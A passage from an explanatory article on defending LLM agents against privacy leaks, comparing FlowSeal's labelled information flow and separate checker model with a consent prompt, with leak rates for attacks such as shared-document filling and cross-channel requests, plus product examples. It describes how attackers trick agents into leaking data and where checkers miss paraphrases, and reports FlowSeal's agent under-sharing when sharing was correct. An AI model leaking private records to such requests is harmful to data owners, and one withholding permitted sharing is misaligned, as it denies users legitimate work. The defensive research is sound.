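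Their defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and intercepts every outgoing call. If the agent has read private records and the recipient has no permission to see them, a separate language model compares the records with the proposed message and decides whether it reveals anything. This model does not see the conversation, so the attacker can't influence it with a story about why the agent should share the data. The table compares FlowSeal with an earlier defence, a prompt that tells the agent to verify identities and obtain consent:

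| How the attacker gets the data | Private items leaked, consent prompt | Private items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to fill in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks the agent to delete false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Requests the data in one channel and receives it in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal leaked nothing under the deletion attack, while another defence, PrivacyChecker, leaked 34.7% of the private items.

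The labels alone did not achieve this. When the researchers replaced the separate model with a rule that always blocked messages to unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed them, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of the private items. FlowSeal's code guarantees that the check happens, but a language model makes the difficult decision. That model can miss a paraphrase, and the proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes its mistakes.

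FlowSeal was also too cautious when sharing was correct. In one test, the owner of the data would consent if asked. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the private items it should have shared, while agents with the four other defences in the test shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal's agent shared less mainly because it asked for consent less often. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions, so their results don't show how FlowSeal would perform against tool poisoning.

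### Adoption in products

Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental feature for developers, not as a default in a finished agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes a different approach in GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Codex, which ask the user before writing a file or running a command. It is unclear whether any commercial agent applies information-flow control by default. A vendor could do so without announcing it, as OpenAI introduced its `url_safe` check without explaining how it worked.

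Some products already apply a narrow form of information-flow control. Claude's fetch tool, for example, restricts one argument by its origin, opening an address only if it came from the user or a search. This rule doesn't require labeling the user's documents and rarely interferes with other work. But it covers only that tool, so the agent can still put private data in an email or a call to another server.
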